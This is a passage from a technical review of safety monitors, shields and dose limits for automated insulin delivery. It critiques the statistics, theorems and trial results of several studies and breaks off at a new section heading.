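The proposed monitor gave earlier warnings in every row, and the overall difference was statistically significant in all three groups. It could not have given later warnings, because the mean forecast always lies inside the predicted range. Whenever the mean crosses a limit, the edge of the range has crossed it too, so the proposed monitor raises every alarm that the baseline raises and some additional ones. The experiment measures how much earlier the warnings are and how many of the additional alarms are false.

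Warning time alone does not account for false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every step would achieve the longest possible time. The F1 score, which again counts staying in range as the positive result, falls when the monitor misses a violation or raises a false alarm. In adults, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.93, which shows that the additional alarms were mostly justified.

In adolescents, the overall F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The proposed monitor catches every violation that the baseline catches, so only additional false alarms can explain the fall. For an F1 score of F, the share of safe samples with a false alarm is at most 1 − F/(2 − F), which is about 13 percent for adults, 18 percent for children and 45 percent for adolescents. If 23 percent of the adolescent test samples contained violations, as in the data as a whole, the adolescent share must also be at least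 28 percent. A controller that acted on every alarm would then change the dose unnecessarily in more than a quarter of safe situations.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the adolescents' glucose was harder to predict because it varied more. Their variability index was 1.96, against 1.69 for adults and 1.80 for children. However, the baseline used the same forecasts and scored higher, so difficult forecasts alone don't explain the result. It seems more likely that the greater variability made the ranges too wide. The score for low glucose, the more urgent hazard, fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

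### A week with the adaptive controller

In the closed-loop test, Dong and colleagues compared the complete adaptive system with the original basal-bolus controller. The table shows the percentage of time at each glucose level:

| Group | Controller | In range (70–180) | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Original | 90.9 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Adults | Adaptive | 96.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Adolescents | Original | 80.9 | 4.2 | 14.9 |
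| Adolescents | Adaptive | 85.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 |
| Children | Original | 63.6 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| Children | Adaptive | 74.8 | 19.3 | 5.9 |

Time in range rose significantly in all three groups, by about 78 minutes a day for adults, 62 minutes for adolescents and 160 minutes for children. Both low and high glucose became less common in every group.

The children's time in range passed the clinical target of 70 percent, but they still spent more than four and a half hours a day below 70 mg/dL, down from about seven hours with the original controller. A constant basal rate that causes this much hypoglycemia is probably too high for these patients, so a lower constant rate might have achieved part of the improvement.

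The average number of hazards also fell in every group, but the change was statistically significant only for adults (p = 0.01, compared with 0.09 for adolescents and 0.33 for children). The measure counts a ten-minute dip and a five-hour low as one hazard each, so a controller can greatly reduce the time spent low without preventing many episodes. That may have happened in children, whose time below 70 fell by a third.

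With ten patients per group, a few unusual patients can also determine whether a result is significant. The p-values for time in range were 0.01 for adults, 0.02 for adolescents and 0.03 for children. The study made six comparisons, three for time in range and three for hazards. A standard correction for six tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the adult results come close to that. Even a very small p-value would support conclusions about other virtual patients from the same simulator, but not necessarily about real patients.

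In the data used to build the predictors, violations were about twice as common in adult samples as in adolescent ones. The closed-loop test showed the opposite pattern, which is unexplained. Adolescents using the original controller spent 19.1 percent of the time out of range, and adults 9.1 percent. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a one-hour sample counts as a violation if even one reading is out of range, but this seems unlikely to reverse the order of the groups. Dong and colleagues do not say whether the same controller and meal plans produced both sets of data. If the controller or meal plans differed, the networks were forecasting under conditions unlike those they were trained on.

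### Earlier boluses or adjusted basal insulin

The adaptive controller differs from the original in both bolus timing and basal rate. Dong and colleagues tested the two changes only together, so either could be responsible for most of the improvement.

In real patients, the timing of insulin alone can have a large effect. Across clinical studies in type 1 diabetes, Slattery and colleagues found that taking rapid-acting insulin 15 to 20 minutes before a meal, rather than immediately before, reduced glucose after the meal by about 30 percent and caused less hypoglycemia. In children and adolescents, Mozzillo, Franceschi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Prandial Timing of Insulin Bolus in Youths with Type 1 Diabetes*, linked a bolus before the meal to a lower glucose peak one to two hours later.

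A randomized trial by Horton, Anderson and colleagues (2026), *Premeal insulin administration lowers postprandial blood glucose*, isolated the effect of timing. Eighteen people with type 1 diabetes drank the same liquid meal on two days, taking the same dose of insulin 15 minutes before the meal on one day and 15 minutes after it began on the other. People with automated pumps switched to manual mode three hours before each test to keep their basal insulin similar. Average glucose peaked at 219 mg/dL with the early dose and 257 mg/dL with the late one. This difference may be larger than Dong and colleagues should expect from moving a bolus that the original controller delivers at mealtime, because the trial's late dose came after the meal had started.

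The closed-loop results hint at which change mattered. In adolescents, 3.4 of the 4.3 percentage points gained came from a reduction in high glucose. An earlier bolus would tend to produce this, but a higher basal rate could too. In children, 10.1 of the 11.2 points came from a reduction in low glucose. Reducing or stopping basal insulin is the obvious explanation, but Slattery and colleagues' findings suggest that better bolus timing could also have helped.

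A further simulation could settle the question by giving each virtual patient the same week of meals four times: with neither change, only the earlier bolus, only the adjusted basal rate, and both. Fixing the earlier bolus at 15 or 20 minutes before each meal would be especially informative, because if this achieved most of the improvement, a reminder to take insulin earlier might be almost as useful as the neural network and the monitor.

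The closed-loop test also does not show how much the predicted range contributes. The original controller uses no forecast, so the comparison mixes the benefit of having any forecast with the benefit of checking a whole range. Dong and colleagues could separate the two by applying the same dosing rules to the mean forecast. This is worth testing because the range gave earlier warnings but more false alarms in the adolescent results.

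### Known meals, a simple baseline and a short forecast

The adaptive controller has an important advantage over the original because it receives the next meal's start time and size in advance, while the original needs this information only when the patient eats. Patients often don't announce meals, but Dong and colleagues describe no test in which a patient even delays or skips a planned meal. The simulation therefore leaves out one of the main kinds of uncertainty that led them to use a predicted range.

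The original controller is also much simpler than a current commercial system. Xie (2018), in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, describes the equivalent controller in a public version of the simulator as "the most basic". Tandem's Control-IQ+ automatically increases, decreases or suspends basal insulin in response to predicted glucose, according to Innolitics' *K243823* (2025), a copy of the US clearance record. It can also deliver a correction bolus when it predicts high glucose, which the adaptive controller cannot do. A comparison with such a controller would show whether the STL-U monitor adds anything to methods that patients already use.

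The 30-minute forecast in Dong and colleagues' study is not unusual, since Control-IQ+ also forecasts only 30 minutes ahead (Tandem Diabetes Care, *Control-IQ+ Technology*, 2026). But rapid-acting insulin stays active for 3 to 6.5 hours, depending on the type (*Therapeutics of Diabetes Mellitus*), so most of a dose's effect comes after the forecast ends.

This matters most when the controller adds insulin. Suppose glucose stays high for two hours after a meal, and the forecast keeps the basal rate at 150 percent for that time. For a patient with a default rate of 1 unit per hour, this adds one unit, enough to lower glucose by about 40 mg/dL. If the meal bolus was already large enough, the extra unit may push glucose too low later. The monitor will not predict this until the low is within half an hour, by which time most of the extra insulin is already in the body.

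The network's input window is equally short, covering only the previous 30 minutes. A bolus delivered 45 minutes before a meal is therefore outside the window when the patient starts eating, although the insulin may not yet have reached its peak effect. The network then has to infer the bolus from the recent glucose curve. Zhou and colleagues' rules avoid this problem by including insulin on board, and adding it to the network's inputs would be a simple improvement to test.

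## Filtering the recommendations of a learned dosing policy

Unlike Dong and colleagues' dosing rules, a learned policy cannot be checked by reading it, because it computes a dose directly from measurements using thousands of fitted weights. One safeguard is to train the policy under a safety constraint. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies trained this way remain safe for new patients, and whether a shield helps when they do not.

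### Training under a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions in a simulator and gradually changes to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second score, the cost, and limits it:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here s is the state, a is the action, R is the reward, C is the cost and d is the limit. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and E means the average over many runs.

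Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms that enforce the limit in different ways. PPO-Lag penalizes the policy for each unit of cost and increases the penalty while the average cost is over the limit. CPO changes the policy in small steps, each chosen so that the estimated cost stays within the limit. PCPO first improves the reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint.

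Because the limit applies to an average, good days can offset a terrible one. Ignoring γ, nine days with a cost of 50 each and one with a cost of 500 average 95, within the study's limit of 100.

The cost function also reflects someone's judgment about which glucose levels are worst. Near the limits of the range, it penalizes low glucose much more heavily than high glucose. A steady 50 mg/dL (20 below the range) is penalized 8.5 times as much as a steady 200 (20 above it). Further out, the order can reverse. A steady 300 mg/dL is penalized nearly twice as much as a steady 50, although 50 is the more urgent danger. This may be one reason most of the trained policies caused more low-glucose events than high ones.

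### One training patient and nine new ones

Every five minutes, the policy can recommend a bolus, a meal or both, while basal insulin stays at a fixed rate based on body weight. Unlike a pump controller, it can raise glucose by recommending a meal. Its 14 inputs include the sensor reading and trend, the insulin on board from boluses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. The virtual patients follow every recommendation that passes basic checks, but real patients may not. For example, the checks reject any bolus when glucose is below 70 mg/dL or within an hour of the previous bolus.

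The study covered type 1 diabetes, and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump. For each type and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained the policies on one virtual patient and tested them on the nine others for seven simulated days. Training took five million steps, or more than 47 years of simulated time.

Averaged over the three types of diabetes, CPO kept the training patients in range 87.28 percent of the time but the new patients only 76.73 percent. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, rose from 36.74 to 38.75 percent, but only because it had never learned to control glucose. On the training patients, the other seven had all met the study's safety criteria, a time in range above 80 percent and an average risk index below 5, but none met them on the new patients. The risk index averages the same glucose risk function that Zhou and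 colleagues used to label hazards.

Kwon and colleagues call this drop the safety generalization gap. Some gap was almost inevitable, because a policy trained on one patient cannot learn how patients differ. They chose a single patient to reflect the scarcity of real patient data, but the simulator has ten in each age group. Training on five and testing on the other five would show how much of the gap comes from the constrained algorithms and how much from the choice of training data. The result still matters for safety claims because it shows that a policy can satisfy its constraint for one patient and violate the same criteria for others in the same age group.

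### How the shield chooses

The shield leaves the trained policy's weights unchanged. The policy assigns a probability to each combination of bolus level and meal size, and the shield adjusts these probabilities:

1. It takes the bolus levels that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.
3. It flags a pair if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a limit somewhat under 180.
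4. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of each flagged pair's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the policy gives a 20 percent probability to no bolus, 50 percent to one unit and 30 percent to two units, all without food. If only the forecast for two units falls below 80, a penalty of 5 multiplies the two-unit dose's probability by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. After rescaling, the policy recommends two units about once in 350 such decisions.

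The shield applies two fixed rules alongside the forecasts. When glucose is between 70 and 180, it penalizes all but the two lowest bolus levels. When glucose is below 60, it strongly favors rescue carbohydrates, such as 15 grams, and penalizes every bolus.

The forecast comes from a model called BA-NODE. It uses neural networks to describe how a hidden state of the body changes over time, and integrates these changes to produce several basic glucose curves. It then adapts to a patient by finding the weights w that best combine the curves to match that patient's recent data:

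w* = argmin ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

G contains the basic curves, y contains the glucose changes that followed, and the λ term discourages extreme weights. If two curves predict falls of 30 and 10 mg/dL, and fitting to the patient's data gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the forecast is a fall of 25 mg/dL. These weights can change without retraining the networks. The inputs include insulin on board, which Dong and colleagues' predictor lacked.

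### What the safety theorem requires

The shield's theorem assumes that, for any action, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the forecast overestimates glucose by no more than ε throughout the forecast period. If the shield rejects every action with a forecast below 70 + ε, any action it permits keeps glucose at or above 70 with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The proof takes one step. With ε = 10, forecast glucose stays at or above 80 for any permitted action. If the forecast is too high by at most 10, real glucose stays at or above 70. A similar argument covers high glucose.

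It is hard to show that the assumption is true. Kwon and colleagues chose a 10 mg/dL margin because it was about twice the forecast's typical error of 4.42 in their main accuracy test. In a separate test on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was 12.8 for adults, 16.3 for adolescents and 30.0 for children, apparently also in mg/dL. Adapting the weights to each patient reduced these errors by only 2 to 4 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a forecast for a single time step would be too high by more than this margin about 27 percent of the time for adults and 40 percent for children. The chance of at least one such error over a whole forecast period would be higher. Conformal calibration could set a margin from measured errors, but the margin for children would have to be far larger than 10 mg/dL.

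To support the theorem as stated, the error limit α has to hold in each situation where the shield makes a decision, not just on average. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts are more than 10 too high, so the average error rate is 5 percent. These forecasts make dangerous actions look safe, so the shield is especially likely to permit those actions. If it permits 200 actions, including those 50, a quarter of the permitted actions could be unsafe.

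The finite penalties create another gap, because the theorem covers actions that the shield permits, but a policy can still choose a flagged action despite its penalty. If a policy gives a flagged dose a probability of 99.9 percent, a penalty of 5 lowers that to 87 percent, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to about 4 percent. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty for each algorithm based on performance on validation data, so they could have selected a weaker penalty if it gave better results on average.

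The printed rules can also favor doses that the shield has not checked. If glucose is already 200, every forecast starts above the upper limit, so the shield flags every pair on its list. The penalties cancel out among those pairs, but bolus levels outside the list keep their full weight. If the listed levels had a combined probability of 99 percent, a penalty of 10 would leave the unlisted levels with more than 99 percent. The rule against large boluses does not help, because it applies only up to 180. The good average results suggest that the code handles this case differently, or that the list usually includes nearly every bolus level.

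The shield also turns off its predictive checks when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it recommend food repeatedly. A patient at 75 mg/dL and falling can therefore still receive a small bolus, and the shield does not recommend food until glucose is below 60. The simulator's own checks reject every bolus when glucose is below 70, but a real system would need an equivalent check.

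Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals may invalidate the forecasts. A skipped meal could be worse, because the forecast includes the time and size of the next scheduled meal and may predict a rise in glucose that never comes. The forecast would then be too high, and the theorem assumes that this kind of error is small.

### Results in type 1 diabetes

Kwon and colleagues compared the predictive shield with no shield and with a shield made only of fixed rules. The fixed rules call for food below 70 mg/dL, block boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and force a correction bolus above 250 if there are less than 2 units of insulin on board. Each cell gives the result for no shield, then fixed rules, then the predictive shield:

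| Algorithm | Time in range (%) | Low-glucose events (%) | High-glucose events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 81.7 / 82.7 / 86.9 | 12.4 / 1.8 / 5.5 | 0.3 / 7.1 / 0.2 |
| CUP | 74.4 / 69.1 / 74.9 | 11.3 / 3.5 / 10.2 | 5.4 / 16.7 / 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 81.1 / 73.5 / 84.0 | 7.8 / 3.1 / 6.0 | 3.1 / 11.9 / 1.6 |
| CRPO | 77.1 / 75.0 / 85.2 | 13.1 / 2.3 / 10.3 | 2.9 / 12.7 / 0.3 |
| PCPO | 34.6 / 34.3 / 34.9 | 7.6 / 4.0 / 6.2 | 36.7 / 39.1 / 36.9 |
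| PPO-Lag | 78.7 / 73.2 / 85.8 | 13.3 / 3.5 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 14.2 / 2.4 |
| RCPO | 80.6 / 78.0 / 87.8 | 11.9 / 2.9 / 8.5 | 2.1 / 10.2 / 0.1 |
| TRPO-Lag | 78.2 / 78.3 / 83.8 | 13.4 / 2.0 / 6.1 | 2.1 / 11.0 / 2.7 |

The event percentages are not shares of time, and they do not add up to 100 with time in range.

The predictive shield lowered the risk index and reduced low-glucose events for all eight algorithms. High-glucose events rose slightly for four of them, so the paper's claim that the shield reduced these events for every algorithm is wrong.

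A separate summary in the paper, with slightly different figures, gives the average gain in time in range as 6.08 percentage points. This is roughly the average for six of the eight algorithms, excluding CUP and PCPO, which did not improve in that summary. The average over all eight is about 4.5 points. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract come from patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump.

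Fixed rules reduced time in range for six of the eight algorithms and raised the risk index for all of them. The rules respond to current glucose and don't account for what is about to happen. Suppose a patient whose glucose is 95 and falling is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. The rules block the bolus before the meal and don't force a correction until glucose passes 250. That late correction can push glucose too low, which leads to rescue food and another rise. Kwon and colleagues describe such swings, and glucose variability increased for seven of the eight algorithms.

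The same rules produced fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield in every row. They call for food at 70 instead of 60 and block boluses earlier, which probably explains much of the difference. For someone at high risk of severe hypoglycemia, fewer lows could matter more than a better time in range. Raising the predictive shield's rescue threshold to 70 would show whether it can prevent more lows without causing as many highs.

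Kwon and colleagues say that fixed rules can also do better when the underlying policy is poor, and give CUP and PCPO as examples. The type 1 results don't show this, because both algorithms had a higher time in range with the predictive shield than with fixed rules. CUP is also an odd example of a poor policy, because its time in range, averaged over the three types of diabetes, was the highest of all eight algorithms on both the training patients and the new ones.

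The comparison does not show how much the forecasts contribute. The predictive shield also discourages large boluses whenever glucose is in range, and this fixed rule applies most of the time. Running the shield with that rule and the rescue rule, but no forecasts, would separate the two effects. Neither shield can reduce basal insulin, so the fixed-rule version is weaker than a commercial system that suspends basal insulin.

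### Limiting the dose without a forecast

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) limits a learned dosing algorithm without assuming that its predictions are correct. Every five minutes, the system runs both the learned algorithm, which uses a neural network to anticipate meals and deliver insulin early, and a PID controller that responds only to sensor readings and past doses.

They argue that over a long enough period, every correct algorithm must deliver the same total amount of insulin, because food determines how much the body needs. A good learned algorithm should therefore differ from the PID controller mainly in timing. The software adds up the difference between their doses over the past three hours. The learned algorithm controls the pump as long as its total exceeds the PID controller's by no more than three hours' worth of basal insulin. Beyond that, the software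 reduces the learned algorithm's dose to stay within the limit.

For a patient who needs 1 unit of basal insulin per hour, the learned algorithm can get up to 3 units ahead of that need. If it doses for a dinner that the patient skips, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, those 3 units could lower glucose by up to 120 mg/dL if nothing offset them. The pump can withhold basal insulin for the next three hours while the glucose that the body produces uses up the extra insulin. Glucose may still fall too low in the meantime, a risk that Venugopalan and colleagues accept. A network that is always wrong, or that an attacker has altered, still cannot exceed this 3-unit limit.

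The limit was tested on 21 virtual patients by multiplying the learned algorithm's doses by ten. Without the limit, glucose was below 70 mg/dL all the time. With it, patients spent 78.22 percent of the time in range, compared with 88.44 percent when the algorithm worked normally and had no limit. This is a large improvement, but the paper does not divide the remaining time, nearly 22 percent, into low and high glucose, so the result does not show whether the system met its stated goal of keeping glucose below 70 mg/dL for less than 4 percent of the time. The attack was also crude, and a subtler one could stay within the limit and deliver the extra insulin when it would do most harm, such as just before sleep.

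The limit also restrains a network that works well:

| Time in range (%) | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller alone | 88.3 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Learned algorithm, no limit | 93.5 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| Learned algorithm, with limit | 92.9 | 82.4 | 85.4 |

Adults and children kept most of the benefit of the learned algorithm, but adolescents lost nearly all of it.

If a patient suddenly becomes more sensitive to insulin, for example during exercise, the PID controller may also deliver too much. A separate runtime monitor therefore compares the observed change in glucose with the change the system predicts. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the system stops insulin delivery. If this continues for more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. For smaller differences, it raises the glucose target by up to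 10 mg/dL.

### Proving the code and using it

Venugopalan and colleagues kept the most sensitive software small so that they could prove parts of it correct. Their core dosing function has 25 lines, compared with 1,192 for the same function in OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system. They translated important functions into Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets its stated conditions. This revealed nine bugs, all in parts that seemed less important, such as user settings, but could affect dosing indirectly.

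Software can read only the sensor, so the Dafny version includes a variable for the patient's true glucose that exists only in the proof. The proof assumes that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated limits. It can show that the code performs its checks correctly for any true glucose consistent with the reading, but it can't show that those checks will keep the patient in range. The researchers translated the corrected code back into the app by hand and used tests to check that the two versions matched.

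Another check covers the pump driver, the software that turns a dose into commands for the pump. Its 14,500 lines were too complex to include in the proof, so a small program compares each insulin command with the dose the system requested. If the two don't match, the program blocks further commands and hands control to the user. If the driver fails to pass on an order to stop delivery, the program sends the order itself. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the program caught every command the researchers added, changed or removed.

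Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS, but it controlled insulin for only one of them. During one week with the learned algorithm, this person spent 97.2 percent of the time in range and none below 70 mg/dL. In the preceding two months, using only the PID controller, the figures were 96.3 and 0.67 percent. One week of data from one person who already had excellent control can't show that the algorithm caused the difference. During that week, the limit led the system to use the PID controller's command 27.1 percent of the time, even though nobody had tampered with the network.

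Later, the monitor for unexpected falls in glucose triggered about 1,600 times over 90 days for the same person. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so the system never had to switch to manual dosing. In the latest week, the researchers and the user examined the five episodes that lasted at least half an hour and attributed all of them to exercise.

The other six people used only the app's low-glucose alerts, which are based on a straight line fitted to the last 20 minutes of readings and extended 15 minutes ahead. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent over two months. There was no control group, so some of the drop may have come from people paying more attention to their glucose during a study.

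### A proved glucose range for limited meals

Singh and colleagues take the opposite approach to a learned policy. Their Glycemic Safety Tube calculates the insulin rate from a few formulas, which makes it possible to prove that glucose stays in range in the Bergman model. The controller works in three stages:

1. It sets a desired level of insulin action, which is zero when glucose is at or below the middle of the range (125 mg/dL) and reaches its maximum at 180.
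2. It compares this with the estimated insulin action and sets a desired level of insulin in the blood.
3. It compares that with the estimated insulin in the blood and sets the pump rate, between zero and the pump's maximum.

The proof shows that at the first moment glucose could reach a limit, it would already be moving back into range. At 180 mg/dL, insulin must lower glucose faster than the meal raises it. If a meal adds 3.6 mg/dL per minute, this requires an insulin action of about 0.02 per minute, because 0.02 × 180 = 3.6.

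At the lower limit, the pump is off. With a basal glucose of 80 mg/dL and average parameters, the body raises glucose by only 0.28 mg/dL per minute when it is at 70 mg/dL. For glucose to rise, the remaining insulin action must therefore be below 0.004 per minute, since 0.004 × 70 = 0.28.

These two requirements are hard to meet together because the pump cannot remove insulin. When the desired action is near zero, the actual action may exceed it by less than 0.004. Natural decay removes 2.5 percent of this per minute, or less than 0.0001. The proof requires the desired action to change no faster than that, so a change from 0 to 0.02 must take more than 200 minutes. Glucose usually peaks one to two hours after a meal, so the guarantee seems to exclude many ordinary meals. Singh and colleagues do not give the controller settings or the meal limit they used, so readers cannot check whether the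 simulated meals met the conditions.

The guarantee also depends on estimates, because the sensor cannot measure insulin or its action. A Kalman filter, which combines a model's predictions with new measurements, uses average patient parameters to estimate both. The theorem assumes that the estimates are never wrong by more than three standard deviations, as calculated by the filter. For a patient who differs from the average, the real errors could be larger.

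Glucose never left the 70 to 180 range in simulations based on the Bergman model, including 300 three-day runs in which Singh and colleagues varied the patients' parameters, the meals or both. They then applied the same controller to six virtual patients in a more realistic simulator with 13 state variables instead of three. With meals of 40, 60 and 40 grams of carbohydrate, glucose stayed in range 93.40 percent of the time. It never fell below 70, but every patient spent between 1.25 and 10.42 percent of the time above 180. Singh and colleagues describe extending the guarantee to this larger model as an open problem.

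## What patients do, and what trials with patients show

The virtual patients in the insulin simulations behaved predictably. Dong and colleagues' controller received the time and size of the next meal in advance, and Kwon and colleagues' patients followed every recommendation that passed basic checks. Real patients forget boluses, misjudge portions, go running, and take extra insulin when high glucose is slow to come down. These habits upset different parts of the loop:

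| Behavior | Part of the loop it upsets | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bolus or unannounced meal | Forecast, then action | The forecast leaves out the food, so the pump responds late |
| Late bolus | Action | The bolus adds to insulin that the pump has already given for the same food |
| Wrong carbohydrate count | Forecast and action | The bolus is the wrong size, and the software expects the wrong rise |
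| Exercise | Forecast and requirement | Insulin lowers glucose more than usual, and the ordinary lower limit leaves too little margin |
| Manual override | Action | The same forecast leads to a different dose |
| Extra dose from a patient who distrusts the system | Action, and the forecast if the dose is unrecorded | Two corrections treat the same high reading |

### Missed boluses, wrong counts and exercise

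Thabit, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, tested how a commercial system, CamAPS FX, handles a missed bolus on its own. Adults with type 1 diabetes twice ate a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate without a bolus, once using standard rapid-acting insulin and once using an ultra-rapid version. Over the next four hours, the 17 people with usable data spent 18.9 percent of the time in range with the standard insulin and 23.4 percent with the ultra-rapid version, a difference that could easily be chance. With the standard insulin, they were above 250 mg/dL for 45 percent of the time. Nobody needed food to treat low glucose.

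Time in range is much higher when averaged over a whole day. Medtronic (2026) reports that MiniMed 780G users with the recommended settings spent 76.3 percent of the time in range on days when they missed a bolus. This is compatible with Thabit and colleagues' study, where glucose was out of range for about 3.2 of the four hours after the meal, which is only 13.5 percent of a day. Someone can therefore meet the daily target of 70 percent despite an afternoon of very high glucose. Such afternoons may be common, since Thabit and colleagues also cite evidence that many people with type 1 diabetes routinely miss or delay boluses.

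Overcounting carbohydrates does more harm than undercounting them. For the patient in the earlier examples, one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. If this patient counts a 40-gram meal as 60 grams, the bolus is 2 units too large, enough to lower glucose by an extra 80 mg/dL. The pump can compensate only by withholding basal insulin, which takes two hours at 1 unit per hour. If the patient undercounts, the pump can add the missing insulin later.

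Trial results differ on how much exact carbohydrate counting helps. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024) compared counting with simplified meal announcements in 46 people aged 12 to 20 who used CamAPS FX. Time in range was 70.7 percent with counting and 69.9 percent with simplified announcements, according to the review *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery*. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports a larger difference in a randomized trial of the MiniMed 780G, where adolescents who counted spent 80.3 percent of the time in range and those who chose one of three fixed carbohydrate amounts spent 73.5 percent. The trials used different algorithms and participants, and either could explain why the results differ.

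Exercise is harder to correct because it tends to cause low glucose. *Exercise-Induced Hypoglycemia Prevention in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes*, a trial registration on DecenTrialz, states that by the time software detects exercise, it is often too late to avoid hypoglycemia without fast-acting carbohydrate or another remedy. The requirement should also change during exercise. A reading of 90 mg/dL satisfies "above 70" by 20 mg/dL, which is a comfortable margin for someone at a desk but may be too small at the start of a run. A monitor could use a higher limit during exercise, but only if the patient announces the run or the software detects it in time.

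Some systems let the patient override the controller. CamAPS HX, which needs no meal announcements, has a "Boost" setting that makes insulin delivery more aggressive and an "Ease Off" setting that makes it less aggressive. In the trial described in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, researchers told participants not to use either routinely. An override can give the controller information the sensor lacks, such as a planned bicycle ride. But it also changes the relationship between glucose and dose, so a predictor trained on the controller's normal behavior may be less accurate just when the patient is doing something unusual.

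### When a manual dose adds to an automatic one

Suppose the same patient has a glucose of 220 mg/dL two hours after lunch. The target is 120, so the correction is (220 − 120)/40 = 2.5 units. The pump has already delivered 1.5 units of automatic correction that haven't acted yet, so 1 more unit would be enough. The patient sees only that glucose is still high, decides the system isn't working, and injects 2.5 units with an insulin pen.

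The patient now has 4 units of insulin that have not yet acted. If nothing offsets them, they will lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, to 60. Both doses were reasonable responses to the reading, but together they contain 1.5 units too many.

A 30-minute forecast won't show the problem for some time. If glucose falls steadily over three hours, it will still be about 193 mg/dL half an hour after the injection. It will reach 70 after about 169 minutes, so even with a perfect forecast, the first warning would come at about 139 minutes. Stopping a basal rate of 1 unit per hour for the remaining half hour withholds only 0.5 units, and most of the benefit comes after that. Eating about 15 grams of carbohydrate would make up for the extra insulin.

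If the patient had asked the pump for a correction, its calculator could have subtracted the 1.5 units of insulin on board and suggested 1 unit. Because the pump has no record of the pen injection, its estimate of insulin on board is 2.5 units too low, and it may deliver more insulin while glucose is high.

A limit on manual corrections offers some protection. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a research system that allows a correction of at most 2 units on top of a meal bolus, and only when glucose is above 150. A similar cap on this patient's correction would leave glucose at about 80 instead of 60, but it would not affect a dose from a pen.

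The same double counting can happen even when a patient trusts the system. A patient who forgets the lunch bolus and enters the full meal 90 minutes later gets insulin for food that the automatic corrections have already partly covered.

### Monitoring for departures from intended use

The monitors described so far check whether glucose is becoming dangerous. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose one that checks whether the patient is still using the system as its designers intended. A departure from intended use, which they call an operational deviation, can put the system in a state that nobody tested or for which verification was inconclusive.

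Their general method is to build a model from records of normal operation, set a threshold for how far behavior may depart from it, and alert someone when the data cross that threshold. Their example is a meal that the patient doesn't announce. Food without a meal bolus produces an unusual relationship between glucose and insulin, because glucose rises first and the pump follows. The monitor looks for this pattern as follows:

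1. It takes a glucose trace and the matching record of automatic insulin delivery.
2. It fills a square grid in which each cell relates a point on the glucose trace to a point on the insulin record. The value is a ratio of insulin to glucose change, derived from a minimal model like the one Singh and colleagues use.
3. It turns the grid into a grayscale image.
4. A small neural network, of a type commonly used for photographs, classifies the image as "meal" or "no meal".

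Ngabonziza and colleagues trained a separate network for each patient. The data came from an earlier trial on stress, in which participants ate snacks without taking a bolus. Only five people had enough data, with 55 snacks between them. For each snack, the "meal" data ran from 30 minutes before eating until two hours after, and the "no meal" data covered the next two and a half hours.

Accuracy ranged from 60 to 69 percent. Both classes had the same number of images, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The paper calls the method promising and the results for some patients good, but a monitor with this accuracy would raise many false alarms in daily use. For example, if one period in ten contained an unannounced meal, and the monitor correctly classified 64 percent of periods with such a meal and 64 percent of those without (roughly the average accuracy), only about one alarm in six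 would be correct.

Even 64 percent may be too high. The researchers produced 1,555 images per class from the 55 snacks, or about 28 per snack, so many of the images must be very similar. If images of the same snack appeared in both the training and test data, the networks could have scored well partly by recognizing snacks from training. All the "no meal" periods also began two hours after a snack, so the networks may have learned to tell early digestion from late digestion.

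The method is also slow because the "meal" data include the two hours after eating. Another neural network, tested in a crossover trial of automatic meal dosing, took an average of 25.9 minutes to detect a meal. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* reports that the network found 83.3 percent of meals and that about one in six of its detections was false. False detections matter more in automatic dosing because the system responds with a meal-sized dose of insulin. More mistakes are acceptable in a monitor that only asks the patient "Did you eat?", although patients who are asked too often may stop answering.

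Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that a faulty controller or pump could produce the same pattern. The classifier can't distinguish these faults from a meal, although a patient who has eaten needs more insulin and a pump that isn't delivering needs repair.

### Neural networks that copy a controller

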